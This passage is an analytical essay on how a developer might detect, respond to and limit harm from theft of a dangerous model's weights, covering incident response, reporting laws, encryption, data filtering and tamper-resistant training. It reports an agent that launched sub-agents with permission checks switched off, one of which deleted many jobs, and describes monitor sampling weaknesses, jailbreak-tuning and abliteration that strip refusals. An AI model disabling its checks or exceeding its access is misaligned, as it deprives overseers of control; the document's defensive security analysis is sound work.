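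The engineer should not need a manager's permission to declare a suspected theft. O'Brien and colleagues discuss why a company might hold back from correcting a deployment, including the harm to the company itself, and the same reasons apply to admitting a possible theft. Cancelling a declaration should be harder, and could require a written reason and the agreement of two people, one of them from outside the team that sells the service. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on each published risk assessment. That process suits a document that takes weeks to prepare, but it would be too slow for an alarm in the middle of the night.

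Staff should save evidence before isolating servers because some of it is easy to destroy. Switching off a server erases its memory, which may hold the only trace of the intruder's software. Rinberg and colleagues list saving logs after isolating servers, but that order is safe only if staff disconnect the servers and leave them running. If data is leaving fast enough to complete a copy of the weights within the hour, stopping the transfer matters more than saving evidence.

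Routine deletion also destroys evidence, though more slowly. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of the company's risk assessment, Anthropic is moving towards keeping customers' data for 30 days on its most capable models, partly because some customers' data was not kept at all. If an intruder hid pieces of the weights in ordinary answers, investigators who started on day 40 could not recheck the answers from the first ten days, because they would already have been deleted.

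Anthropic has already investigated one incident without the necessary records. rud.is describes how an employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone, whereas copying a file would have left nothing missing. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but says it can't confirm this because there is no monitoring record.

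When staff cut outbound traffic, they should cut it for the whole environment, not just the machine that triggered the alarm. Rinberg and colleagues describe an attack in which 10,000 servers each send out one ten-thousandth of the weights, or about 100 megabytes per server for a one-terabyte model. Isolating one server would deprive the thief of only a ten-thousandth of the file.

Investigators have to establish which weights the intruder took, because products with different names can share the same weights. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5 to the public and restricts Claude Mythos 5 to invited organisations because of its skill at hacking. According to rud.is, the two have identical weights and differ in the filters around them, so a thief who copied the weights behind the public product would have the restricted model.

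Investigators also have to look for keys. Rinberg and colleagues point out that an intruder who copies an encrypted backup of the weights then needs only the small key that unlocks it. If investigators find that somebody took M's encrypted backup, the theft may not yet be complete. Re-encrypting the backup with a new key would not affect the stolen copy, so they urgently need to find every copy of the old key and destroy or isolate it.

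Replacing credentials works best if staff do it all at once, after investigators have mapped the intruder's access, because an intruder who loses one password but keeps another learns that the company has noticed. The company also needs to rebuild its servers from code that predates the break-in, which Rinberg and colleagues suggest as a trusted reference when the date of the intrusion is known. If the intruder has been inside as long as the average BRICKSTORM group, that code would be more than a year old.

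A report to the government has several audiences. A cybersecurity agency can help expel the intruder and may recognise the group from other cases. The bodies that test AI models need to know which version is involved and what it can do without its filters. Public health authorities would prepare for an attack with a pathogen. A short early message to all of them could name the model and its dangerous capability, and give the estimated chance that someone has copied the model and the time of the next update.

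### Changing the status of the safety case

M's safety case needs a "suspended" status between valid and withdrawn. When staff declare a suspected theft, the developer should suspend claim 5 (that nobody can run M without the safeguards) and claim 6, which depends on claim 5. Regulators would then know that the developer no longer vouches for either claim but has not concluded that they are false.

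A recent case at Anthropic offers a precedent for correcting a published assessment. According to rud.is, from May 2025 to April 2026 Anthropic ran about 133 million exchanges with people hired through outside vendors to rate its models' answers, without the filters meant to block dangerous biology. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later used another model to search the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. It had published its first Risk Report in February 2026, while the filters were still off, and rated one of the risks as very low. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company now says that the rating should have been low, and that the discovery suggests "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown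 to us".

A developer should draw that last inference after any intrusion it missed. But the corrected rating appeared in August, about four months after the gap closed. A four-month delay after a theft of M's weights would be far too long, because anyone deciding how to prepare for an attack would be relying on claim 6 in the meantime.

### Stolen until shown otherwise, or the reverse

Under the plan so far, the developer acts before it knows whether the weights were stolen. It could instead treat them as secure until investigators show that someone has copied them. With the figures used earlier for a moderately good monitor, about four in five alarms are false, so presuming theft would usually be wrong.

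That doesn't settle whether to presume theft, because wrongly doing nothing and wrongly acting cause different amounts of harm. With 95 false alarms for every 25 real ones, presuming theft does less harm overall whenever wrongly doing nothing is more than 3.8 times as harmful as wrongly acting. The ratio of the two harms varies too much between measures for one rule to suit them all.

| Measure | Cost if the alarm is false | Cost of waiting if it is real | Sensible presumption |
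|---|---|---|---|
| Saving logs and stopping deletion | Storage and a few hours' work | Evidence disappears for good | Stolen |
| Cutting non-essential outbound traffic | Late backups and interrupted research | The copy may finish | Stolen |
| Suspending claims 5 and 6 | Awkward questions, and perhaps a delayed release | People rely on a false claim | Stolen |
| Telling government in confidence | Officials' time, and some of their patience | Less warning of an attack | Stolen, with the odds stated |
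| Announcing it to the public | Lasting damage to the company's reputation | Usually small in the first days | Not stolen |
| Withdrawing the service | Every customer loses the model | Depends on whether the intruder is still inside | Not stolen, with exceptions |

A developer that presumes theft also needs a rule for ending the presumption. If "shown otherwise" means proof that nobody copied the weights, the presumption will rarely end, since investigators can rarely prove that. The developer can instead choose in advance a probability of theft below which it will restore claim 5. Suppose an investigation would find evidence of 80% of real thefts, never finds evidence of a theft that didn't happen, and in this case finds nothing. Of the 25 real alarms, five would remain unresolved alongside the 95 false ones, so the chance of theft would be 5%, the same as at the start of the year. To bring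 it below 1%, the investigation would have to be able to find more than 96% of thefts.

A company with poor logs could never meet that standard, so its claim would stay suspended. This is harsh on a company that has lost nothing, but the opposite rule creates worse incentives. If the weights count as secure until someone shows otherwise, a company that keeps fewer records is less likely to have to admit a theft.

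The presumption should also depend on who the alarm points to. In May 2025, eight days before it announced its AI Safety Level 3 protections, Anthropic (2026) amended its policy to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the attackers those protections must stop. Until then it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. According to rud.is' account of the August 2026 report, the protections still don't have to stop such insiders, or states that use chains of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says no leading developer can stop those attackers. So if an alarm points to an engineer with access to the weights, the company can't answer that its defences would have held, because it never claimed they would.

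### Should the developer withdraw its own service?

Withdrawing M would look responsible, but it would not touch the stolen copy. It could even increase the harm. In the earlier formula for added harm, *U*₁ was the harm if every novice used the guarded service and *U*₀ the harm if every novice had M without safeguards. The invented values were 0.2 and 5. Withdrawal removes the harm done through the service, but some of the novices who would have used it may look for the copy instead. If that share is *s*,

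withdrawal reduces harm only if *s* × *U*₀ < *U*₁

With those values, withdrawal reduces harm only if *s* is below 4%. Better safeguards on the official service make *U*₁ smaller, so fewer novices need to switch before withdrawal does more harm than good. If the thief keeps the file private, nobody can switch and withdrawal reduces harm, but only by the 0.2 that the safety case had already accepted.

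Withdrawing the model would also take it away from legitimate users. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to organisations that secure critical software, through Project Glasswing, before releasing its capabilities more widely. If a thief were using a stolen copy to find flaws in that software, withdrawing the original would deprive the defenders of their best tool for finding the same flaws first. For M, the equivalent defenders are vaccine researchers and public health laboratories. The filters limit the help they can get from M, but developers can make exceptions for vetted users, as Anthropic does.

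The argument is different if the intruder is still inside. Once the service stops, customers' answers no longer have to go out, so staff can cut the limit on outbound data almost to zero, and any remaining traffic is easy to notice. An intruder who already has M might also be waiting for its successor or altering the model that customers use.

Withdrawing the model can do the most good when the theft is incomplete. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that their check would slow the hidden theft of a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. If M's developer noticed such a leak on day 100, the thief would have about half the file, and stopping the service would keep them from getting the rest.

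This doesn't usually require withdrawing M permanently. The developer could pause the service, move it to newly built servers with new credentials, and reopen it once outgoing traffic again matches customer requests. If staff can't find how the intruder got in, or the leak resumes after the move, they should keep M offline. In either case, the developer should tell customers and regulators that reopening the service is no evidence about the copy that may have been stolen.

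### What developers have committed to

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is unusual in recommending that developers address theft in their safety argument. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, recommends that a developer of a model like M make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either through the company's products or "via theft of model weights". Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, keeps that wording. M's safety case lacks an argument like this.

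The recommendation has two weaknesses. First, it is meant for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following such recommendations unilaterally, although it expects to meet this one. Second, the precautions it lists for models like M, such as central control of software updates, are meant to prevent opportunistic theft. They would keep out a small team that tried to steal the weights itself, but they do much less to stop a state from stealing the weights and then losing them. For models that could help well-resourced groups make new kinds of weapon, the policy suggests security roughly at RAND's SL4.

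Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets a detection goal that the company calls "eyes on everything". Anthropic would collect and keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious insiders, including AI systems. It linked this goal to models that can automate or greatly speed up research. Version 3.0 contains no procedure for what to do after a theft. In an older version, Anthropic promised to develop internal safety procedures for incident scenarios, but version 3.0's governance commitments do not include this. Anthropic may well have such procedures and keep them private.

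Its most specific plans are in a non-binding description of future safeguards that it published in October 2024. Those safeguards included manual and automatic monitoring of access to the weights, playbooks for investigating alerts, and fake weight files to attract intruders.

| Anthropic document | Names theft? | States a detection capability? | Says what happens afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned safeguards, October 2024 | Yes | Describes methods, but gives no detection rate | Mentions response playbooks without their contents |
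| *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.0, February 2026 | Yes | Sets a goal of complete, searchable logs | No |
| Risk Report, August 2026, as described by rud.is | Yes | Lists monitoring for unusual activity among ten controls | Not among the ten controls |

The ten controls include outbound bandwidth limits, two-person approval, and a requirement that staff with powerful cloud accounts log in again every hour. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. Hiding such details from thieves is reasonable, but an outsider can't tell whether the caveats concern the controls that would detect a theft or those that would only delay one. A regulator would need to see the caveats to estimate *d*.

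The August report gives more detail on how Anthropic monitors its own models, which matters if the thief might be an AI agent working inside the company. According to rud.is, the monitors read all of one category of internal traffic, 5% of a second, 0.2% of a third and 0.02% of the rest. They pass about 50 transcripts a week to human reviewers. The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating for misaligned models all occurred in the traffic it sampled at 0.2%. A researcher from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. A similar exercise aimed at weight theft would test *d* directly.

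Other developers' frameworks also tie security to what a model can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, requires a set standard of security controls once a model reaches the capability level it calls High. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, recommends security based on RAND's levels for each of its capability thresholds. A theft would not change what a model can do, so it would not move the model across any threshold. Google DeepMind also aims to inform governments if a model that has crossed a threshold poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. A stolen M would arguably qualify, but a company under pressure could dispute each part of that condition.

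### What the law requires

Three sets of rules deal directly with incidents at developers of the most capable models.

| | EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a company report a theft that has hurt nobody? | Yes | No | Apparently not, as amended |
| How fast? | Five days | 15 days, or 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
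| When does the clock start? | When the company becomes aware | When it discovers the incident | When it learns of the incident, or of facts that give it a reasonable belief |

The European code is the strictest on this point. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its harm, such as a death, serious damage to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure. The code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, adds serious cybersecurity breaches, expressly including the exfiltration of model weights. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office an initial report within five days, updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the code, but Meta refused.

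California's law, signed in September 2025, counts unauthorised access to a leading model's weights, or their exfiltration, as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a criminal group stole M's weights, the developer would not have to report it to the state unless someone was hurt and the injury could be connected to the theft. The 24-hour reporting rule for imminent danger also applies only to critical safety incidents. The law would probably require a report if M deceived its developer in order to copy itself out, because it covers some kinds of deception by a model even when nobody is injured. It also requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer.

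New York's original bill, which the legislature passed in June 2025, was broader. It counted theft of the weights as a safety incident if the theft gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured. Theft of M's weights would have easily met that test. The governor signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought its definitions much closer to California's, so New York seems to require an injury too. The Act takes effect in January 2027.

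In all three, the reporting deadline starts only when the company knows or believes that an incident has occurred. According to Anthropic's account, as relayed by rud.is, the company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning that contractors had obtained access to Mythos Preview. The model had been reachable for roughly two weeks by then, and The Next Web reports that the company learned of the access from an outside tip. Any reporting deadline would have started only after those two weeks. If an intrusion went undetected for 393 days, the BRICKSTORM average, even the European code would not require a first report until day 398.

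It is also unclear whether an unexplained alarm would start the time limit for reporting. A company that sees a one-in-five chance of theft is hard to describe as aware of one, and a lawyer could reasonably advise that it falls short of New York's standard of reasonable belief. The European code refers to reasonable suspicion as well as established facts, which may be enough to cover such an alarm, but the company decides what is reasonable. A developer that investigates thoroughly is therefore more likely to acquire a duty to report than one that closes the alarm without finding a cause. A regulator could correct this by requiring developers to report every alarm about the weights that they close without an explanation.

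## Does anything reduce the harm once a copy is out?

After a theft, people can make the stolen copy less useful or less dangerous, but they can't switch it off, however promptly the developer reports the theft. Some of the most effective measures have to be in place beforehand.

### Why there is no recall

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, know of no reliable way to stop people using and sharing the copies of an open-weight model they already have. They compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update had made it flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

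M's developer could try to build in a way to disable stolen copies. The program that runs M could require permission from the developer's server before each answer, but a thief would delete that step or run the weights with a program that lacks it. The developer could instead put the check inside the weights by training M to answer only when a request contains a secret phrase. Further training can remove this behavior, however, just as it can remove refusals. Training M to stop working when it receives a certain phrase would have the same weakness, and a copy on the thief's own machines would receive the phrase only if the thief sent it.

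### Encryption and sealed hardware

A thief who takes an encrypted disk or backup cannot run M without the key. But a machine that runs M has to decrypt the weights to use them, and an intruder on that machine can copy them once they are decrypted.

Confidential computing, which *AI Security Priorities* recommends for AI models, narrows this gap. The processor sets aside a protected area whose memory stays unreadable to the rest of the machine, including the cloud company's administrators. For M it might work like this:

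1. The developer stores M's weights encrypted and keeps the key on a separate, well-guarded device.
2. When a machine starts up, its chip measures the software in the protected area and signs a statement of the result. This is called attestation.
3. The device that holds the key compares the statement with a list of approved software, and releases the key only if they match.
4. The protected area decrypts the weights and answers requests, and only the answers leave it.

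If an intruder alters the software to copy the weights out, its measurement also changes, so the machine never receives the key. This would make theft much harder for the cloud provider's staff, whom the developer cannot easily monitor, even if nobody noticed the attempt.

The weights remain exposed to flaws in the approved software. According to *AI Security Priorities*, even the most advanced systems of this kind depend on dozens of components, and a compromise of any one can expose the weights. These systems were not designed to withstand sustained attack by the most capable states. Most current work also covers only running a model, not training one, even though training produces valuable partly trained versions. The protection can hinder the developer too, because investigators can't easily inspect memory designed to be unreadable. Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic,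 to bring the technique into everyday use.

The same agenda proposes a secure weight module, a sealed device that would store the weights and do all the calculation itself. It would take in requests and send out answers, but its hardware would have no instruction for reading out the weights. Banks keep their encryption keys in similar modules, but those do only simple calculations, and this one would need the power of a leading AI chip. It would have no operating system for an intruder to take over, and it would erase its contents if somebody tried to open it. Leading firms estimate that hardware able to resist a state's attempts to open it would take 18 months to four years to develop. The complete module is probably several years from production.

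A thief who stole a whole module might still be able to query M, unless the module needed regular authorization to run. They could not copy or retrain M, so they would have to find jailbreaks to get past its refusals. A thief without a module could still train an imitation on M's answers, and *AI Security Priorities* treats this as an unsolved problem. To make imitation harder, the module could return less detail with each answer or add a little noise, but either change might make M less useful to customers.

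### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Besides using hardware to keep the weights from a thief, a developer can try to make them less dangerous by removing harmful material from the model's training text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public test of this approach, and aimed to produce models that lacked knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

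Their filter had two stages. In the first, a simple program searched every training document for key terms that a language model had taken from 24,453 documents on biology with possible uses in both medicine and weapons. The program kept the roughly 92% of training documents in which it found fewer than two of these terms. In the second, a small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, could read the rest and decide which to remove. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model.

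The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered data. For another, they removed every document that the word list had flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. For a third, they used the classifier to restore harmless documents in the final phase, which reduced the share removed there to about 5%.

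They measured the result with a public set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on this test, so they dropped the questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. They also made a version that hides the alternative answers from the model. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. Their general knowledge did not suffer.

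They then attacked their own models by fine-tuning each one on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over about 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights). The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best existing protections added after training. Fine-tuning on encyclopaedia text quickly undid the other protections but did not bring back the knowledge missing from the filtered models.

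This is the best evidence that a developer can reduce what a thief gets, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, that is about $100, and a group capable of stealing M could spend thousands of times as much. The attack would cost more on a larger model, and a thief would also need suitable text to train on. Still, the experiment provides little evidence of how the models would withstand an attack with a large budget.

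A simpler attack worked better. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Adding circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts how a model processes harmful text, largely prevented this. But none of the protections worked when the researchers combined fine-tuning with the abstracts.

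O'Brien and colleagues point out that if anyone can find the right paper with a search engine, a model that repeats its contents adds little. That is a fair reply about facts, but M might help a novice more by explaining a method and working out why it failed, which the questions did not test. So it is unclear how much of M's danger a filter would have removed.

The need to supply the text can also help a developer. *Deep Ignorance* suggests keeping specialist knowledge in a separate database that the model can consult only for trusted users. Vaccine researchers could then use M with the database, but somebody who stole only the weights would not have the database.

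Results elsewhere are mixed. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt to filter the training data of gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering seems to work better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics or for tendencies such as rudeness. Casper and colleagues also doubt whether it can separate attack from defence when both use the same skills, so it may do little for a model that is dangerous because it can hack.

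Filters also discard useful text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) cites one that caught 98% of the unwanted material, but only 44% of what it removed was unwanted. It removed more than 8% of the developers' training data, a serious loss for a company that sells its model to biologists. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) says that most leading developers already do some basic filtering. When O'Brien and colleagues looked, however, none had published precise details of what it had removed or how well the filter worked, so outsiders cannot judge how much knowledge a stolen model would contain.

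In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combine filtering with a second step. Training normally adjusts a model's weights so that the text it sees becomes easier to predict. Glarou and Jaggi filtered the data and also, at intervals during training, pushed the weights in the opposite direction on the unwanted text. They used medical papers as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. To predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model did, a billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as many tokens of further training as one trained with filtering alone. If relearning cost a thief, say, $50,000 after filtering alone, it would cost over $1 million after both steps. This result is new and comes from very small models. Stronger suppression also did some damage to the models' other knowledge, although the trade-off improved with size.

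All these methods raise a cost that somebody has to pay only once. If a criminal group spends $1 million teaching its copy of M what the filter left out, it can sell or publish the result, and novices can use it without paying for that training themselves. Filtering therefore protects most against thieves who wouldn't bother to retrain the model, and least against a state.

It also comes too late for M, which has already learned the material, so the developer would have to train a new model from the beginning.

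### Training that resists tampering

Other researchers have tried to make models keep refusing harmful requests even when someone hostile controls the weights. One method simulates fine-tuning attacks during training so that the model learns to keep refusing after them. Another is circuit breaking. The researchers hope that removing these protections would take a thief too much effort.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. Five of the models were versions of Meta's Llama 3 that other researchers had specially protected. For each combination of model and attack, the team tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. They rated harmfulness from 0, for a refusal or a useless answer, to 1, for a full and convincing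 answer. Every model, including the protected ones, scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

The most damaging attack was usually jailbreak-tuning, in which the attacker fine-tunes a model to comply with a particular jailbreak. When the researchers removed the limit on how much ability a model could lose, some models became fully compliant but much less competent, so a thief who fine-tunes carelessly could damage the stolen copy.

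Hossain and colleagues also relay that inventors of such defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, but that the best last only several hundred when other teams attack them. Inventors tend to test against the attacks they had in mind, so regulators should be cautious about claims in this field.

Thieves may not need to retrain the model to get harmful output from it. CBS News reports that Mindgard, a security company, took a week to get Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 to produce instructions for bombs and chemical weapons by interfering with the standing instructions that tell the model how to behave. The developer controls those instructions on a hosted service, but anyone with a copy can write their own. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", which means that somebody has removed their refusals. If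 M's copy became public, an abliterated version would probably follow soon.

| Measure before the theft | Could M's developer use it now? | What a thief could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption with keys in hardware | Yes, for much of its service | Exploit a flaw in the software that decrypts the weights, or get the key |
| Secure weight module | No, it is probably several years away | Question a stolen module, or train an imitation on M's answers |
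| Filtered training data | Only for the next model | Use M's general skills, supply the missing texts or teach them to the copy |
| Tamper-resistant training | Yes, but its protection is weak | Remove it with modest further training |

### Removing copies and punishing thieves

The options for reducing harm after a theft depend on who has the copy. A criminal group might sell or publish it, a rival company might build it into products, and a state might keep it for its own staff.

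| Measure after the theft | Criminal group | Company | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takedown requests | Slow public sharing, but don't reach private sales | Little use unless it publishes the copy | No effect |
| Prosecution and lawsuits | Work if police can identify and reach the members | Can be strong if it has property or customers abroad | Very little effect, though sanctions are possible |
| Denying computing power | Weak, because one copy needs few chips | Limits a large service | Limits large-scale use unless the state has enough chips |
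| Patching, vaccines and early access for defenders | Helps | Helps if the product enables attacks | Helps, but states can look for new targets |
| Public warning | Alerts possible victims, and possible buyers | May drive customers away | May cause embarrassment |

After LLaMA leaked in 2023, Meta asked websites to remove copies of the weights and tools for downloading them. But people kept sharing the weights directly through BitTorrent, which has no central site that could remove them.

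Takedowns might still reduce the harm in M's safety case, because a novice is more likely to use a popular website than to look for a private source. In the earlier formula for added harm, *q* was the share of attempts that use the stolen copy, and the total passed the threshold when *q* reached about one in six. A takedown campaign that held *q* at 10% instead of letting it reach 30% would keep the total below the threshold. But the developer would need to keep searching for new copies, and a determined group could repost the file.

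Prosecution can't remove a stolen copy, but it may deter other insiders. A court convicted Linwei Ding more than two years after Google discovered his copying, which is long enough for a stolen model to spread widely. Companies are easier to punish than anonymous criminals because a court can order a company to pay damages and stop selling a product. Such orders are less of a threat to a company that sells only in its own country with its government's approval.

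The equivalent of prosecution for a state is a threat of sanctions or diplomatic consequences. *AI Security Priorities* criticizes the United States for never having said what it would do if a government stole an American model's weights. The agenda says the United States can usually identify who was behind a major cyberattack but finds it harder to prove this in public. Any such threat would also be weaker if thefts tended to go unnoticed, because a spy agency that expected a one-in-five chance of detection could discount the punishment by four-fifths.

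### Denying computing power

A thief needs hardware to run the copy. If cloud companies checked who their customers were, and governments controlled who could buy or rent the best chips, a stolen model might be hard to use.

The United States has recently moved in this direction for other reasons. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 responds to Chinese companies renting computing power overseas that they could not freely buy. It covers data centres anywhere in the world that use certain American chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or certain other restricted countries. Suppliers should also obtain records of how the data centre checks who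 owns its customers.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the set amount equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights of a one-terabyte M would fit on 13 of them, or perhaps 16 with room for the calculations. A thief could therefore run more than 40 copies without reaching the limit. A thousand novices each making ten requests a day would together send one about every nine seconds, which a single copy could probably handle.

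The rule could matter more to a company or state that wanted to offer M to millions of people or use it to train a successor, because both need far more chips. It does nothing about a criminal group in a country that isn't on the restricted list. It also requires cloud companies to identify their customers, but a company may still not know which model a customer is running. Confidential computing would make this harder to find out, because it would hide a stolen copy from the cloud company's staff too.

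Enforcement may be slow and legally uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the same bureau had previously advised that renting out computing power fell outside its export rules, and had supported a proposed law to extend them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore suspected of smuggling chips, before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist only in November 2026, by which time a thief with 16 rented chips could have finished whatever they wanted M for.

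### Protecting what the model could attack

A government or developer that can't control a stolen copy can still protect likely targets. This reduces the harm from every copy, including ones that nobody knows about.

If the stolen model is good at hacking, defenders can use the original to find and repair software flaws before the thief exploits them, as in Project Glasswing. They can often read the source code too. But a repair protects only people who install it, and an attacker needs to find only one victim who hasn't.

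M's case is harder because a vaccine takes far longer to produce than a software update. The developer could tell health authorities which pathogens M helped with in testing, so they could stock treatments and watch for outbreaks. Companies that make DNA to order could examine suspicious orders more closely. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) warn in *AI Emergency Preparedness* that an AI system might help someone design a pathogen unlike known ones, which screening would probably miss. M only helps novices follow existing methods, so screening should work better against its users than against users of a more capable successor.

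Defenders also need to be able to use the model. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's investigators asked leading closed models to help analyze the attack. According to CBS News, the models' safeguards mistook the work for an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face turned to open-weight models. Vaccine laboratories could face the same problem after a theft of M, so the developer should vet them in advance to be able to relax the filters for them within hours.

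A public warning helps people prepare, and it reveals little if the copy is already on a public website. But if a criminal group is trying to sell the copy privately, buyers would learn from a public warning that it is for sale and roughly what it can do. The developer and government could instead warn only the laboratories, hospitals and DNA suppliers that can act on the information.

### What governments have planned

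Wasil and colleagues describe a scenario in which a foreign state steals the weights of a very powerful American model, probably with an insider's help. The developer had paused work on the model because it didn't yet know how to control it. The foreign state instead uses its copy to build more powerful systems. In one version it loses control of them, and in another it uses them to attack other countries.

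Wasil and colleagues think that the government has few options once the weights are out. For this scenario they therefore discuss prevention, whereas for their two others they set out how the government might respond. To prevent a theft, it could order a security lockdown of the data centre, disrupt the attacker's operations or negotiate with the suspected attacker. After a theft, they suggest, it may need an agreement with everyone who holds the weights.

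Wasil and colleagues do not develop that last idea, but it is more promising while only one state has the copy. That state could suffer from a pandemic as much as anyone. The American government could tell it privately what M can help a novice do, and urge it to guard the file as closely as a dangerous virus. This would not stop the state from using M, but it might stop M from reaching the novices in the safety case. The American government would have to reveal that it knew about the theft, which might expose how it found out.

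Wasil and colleagues also recommended a dedicated emergency unit, written plans for specific scenarios and regular drills. Two years later, *AI Security Priorities* still lists simulated model-theft exercises as work to be done, and says that existing incident response plans largely leave out model theft. Governments may have secret plans, but there is little public evidence of a tested one. The newest body is a cross-party group in the US House of Representatives, launched in November 2026. Lau and colleagues report that it intends to respond rapidly when AI systems malfunction or are compromised, drawing on contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies. Its task is to assess the causes and inform Congress, so it could not find or disable a stolen copy.

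### What detection buys

Many of the measures after a theft begin only if somebody notices it. If *d* is the detection probability and *r* is the share of the harm that a response averts once the developer has noticed, then

share of expected harm averted = *d* × *r*

If the developer detects half of all thefts and its response prevents 20% of the harm from each detected theft, the expected harm falls by 10%.

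| | Response averts 20% | Response averts 50% |
|---|---|---|
| *d* = 20% | 4% | 10% |
| *d* = 50% | 10% | 25% |
| *d* = 90% | 18% | 45% |

These figures are based on the assumption that the developer is equally likely to notice every theft, however harmful. The thieves who do the most damage may well be the hardest to detect. Suppose criminal groups commit half the thefts and states commit the other half, and the developer detects 90% of the criminal groups' thefts and 10% of the states'. The average *d* is 50%. But if the states' thefts cause 80% of the harm, the detected thefts cause only 26% of it (0.9 × 20% plus 0.1 × 80%). With *r* at 20%, the response averts about 5% of the harm, half as much as the simple calculation gave. A state may also be able to ignore most of the response, which would lower the figure further.

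Detection may help more if it comes long before the harm. Suppose a foreign intelligence service steals M in January, and a criminal group steals the file from that service in October and publishes it. The world would learn of the theft in October anyway. If the developer noticed in January, health authorities would have nine extra months to prepare, and *r* might be 50% instead of 20%. Noticing in September would give them only a few extra weeks.

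Measures taken before the theft reduce the harm even if nobody notices it. If they avert a share *b* of the harm from every theft, then

share of harm remaining = (1 − *b*) × (1 − *d* × *r*)

If *b* is 20%, *d* is 50% and *r* is 20%, then 72% of the expected harm remains. The earlier measures alone would avert 20% of the harm, while detection and response alone would avert 10%. For detection and response to avert as much as the earlier measures, the developer would have to double *r* to 40% or detect every theft.

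The comparison depends on *b*, which nobody has measured for a leading model. For M's successor, *b* could be large if the developer filters the training data and the likely thief is a criminal group with little money. It could be close to zero if the thief is a state that can afford to teach the model what the filter removed. M has already been trained, so its developer has to rely mainly on encryption, which may prevent a theft but doesn't limit the harm once a thief has usable weights.

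## What can a safety case claim if theft cannot be ruled out?

M's developer can't show that nobody has copied the weights, and it can't recall a copy. To keep claim 6, that M does not raise the risk of an attack above the threshold, it needs an argument that still works when strangers are running M without its safeguards. Such an argument rests on a fallback claim, and there are five main candidates:

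1. M cannot do serious harm even without its safeguards.
2. A stolen copy adds little to what open-weight models already allow.
3. Only a few actors could steal M, and they would neither cause the harm nor let others cause it.
4. M is dangerous only until defences catch up.
5. The weights do not contain the dangerous knowledge.

### No serious harm without safeguards

An inability argument is the strongest fallback because it holds no matter who the thief is. The evidence has to come from tests that allow for whatever a hostile owner might do, and M has already failed its developer's tests.

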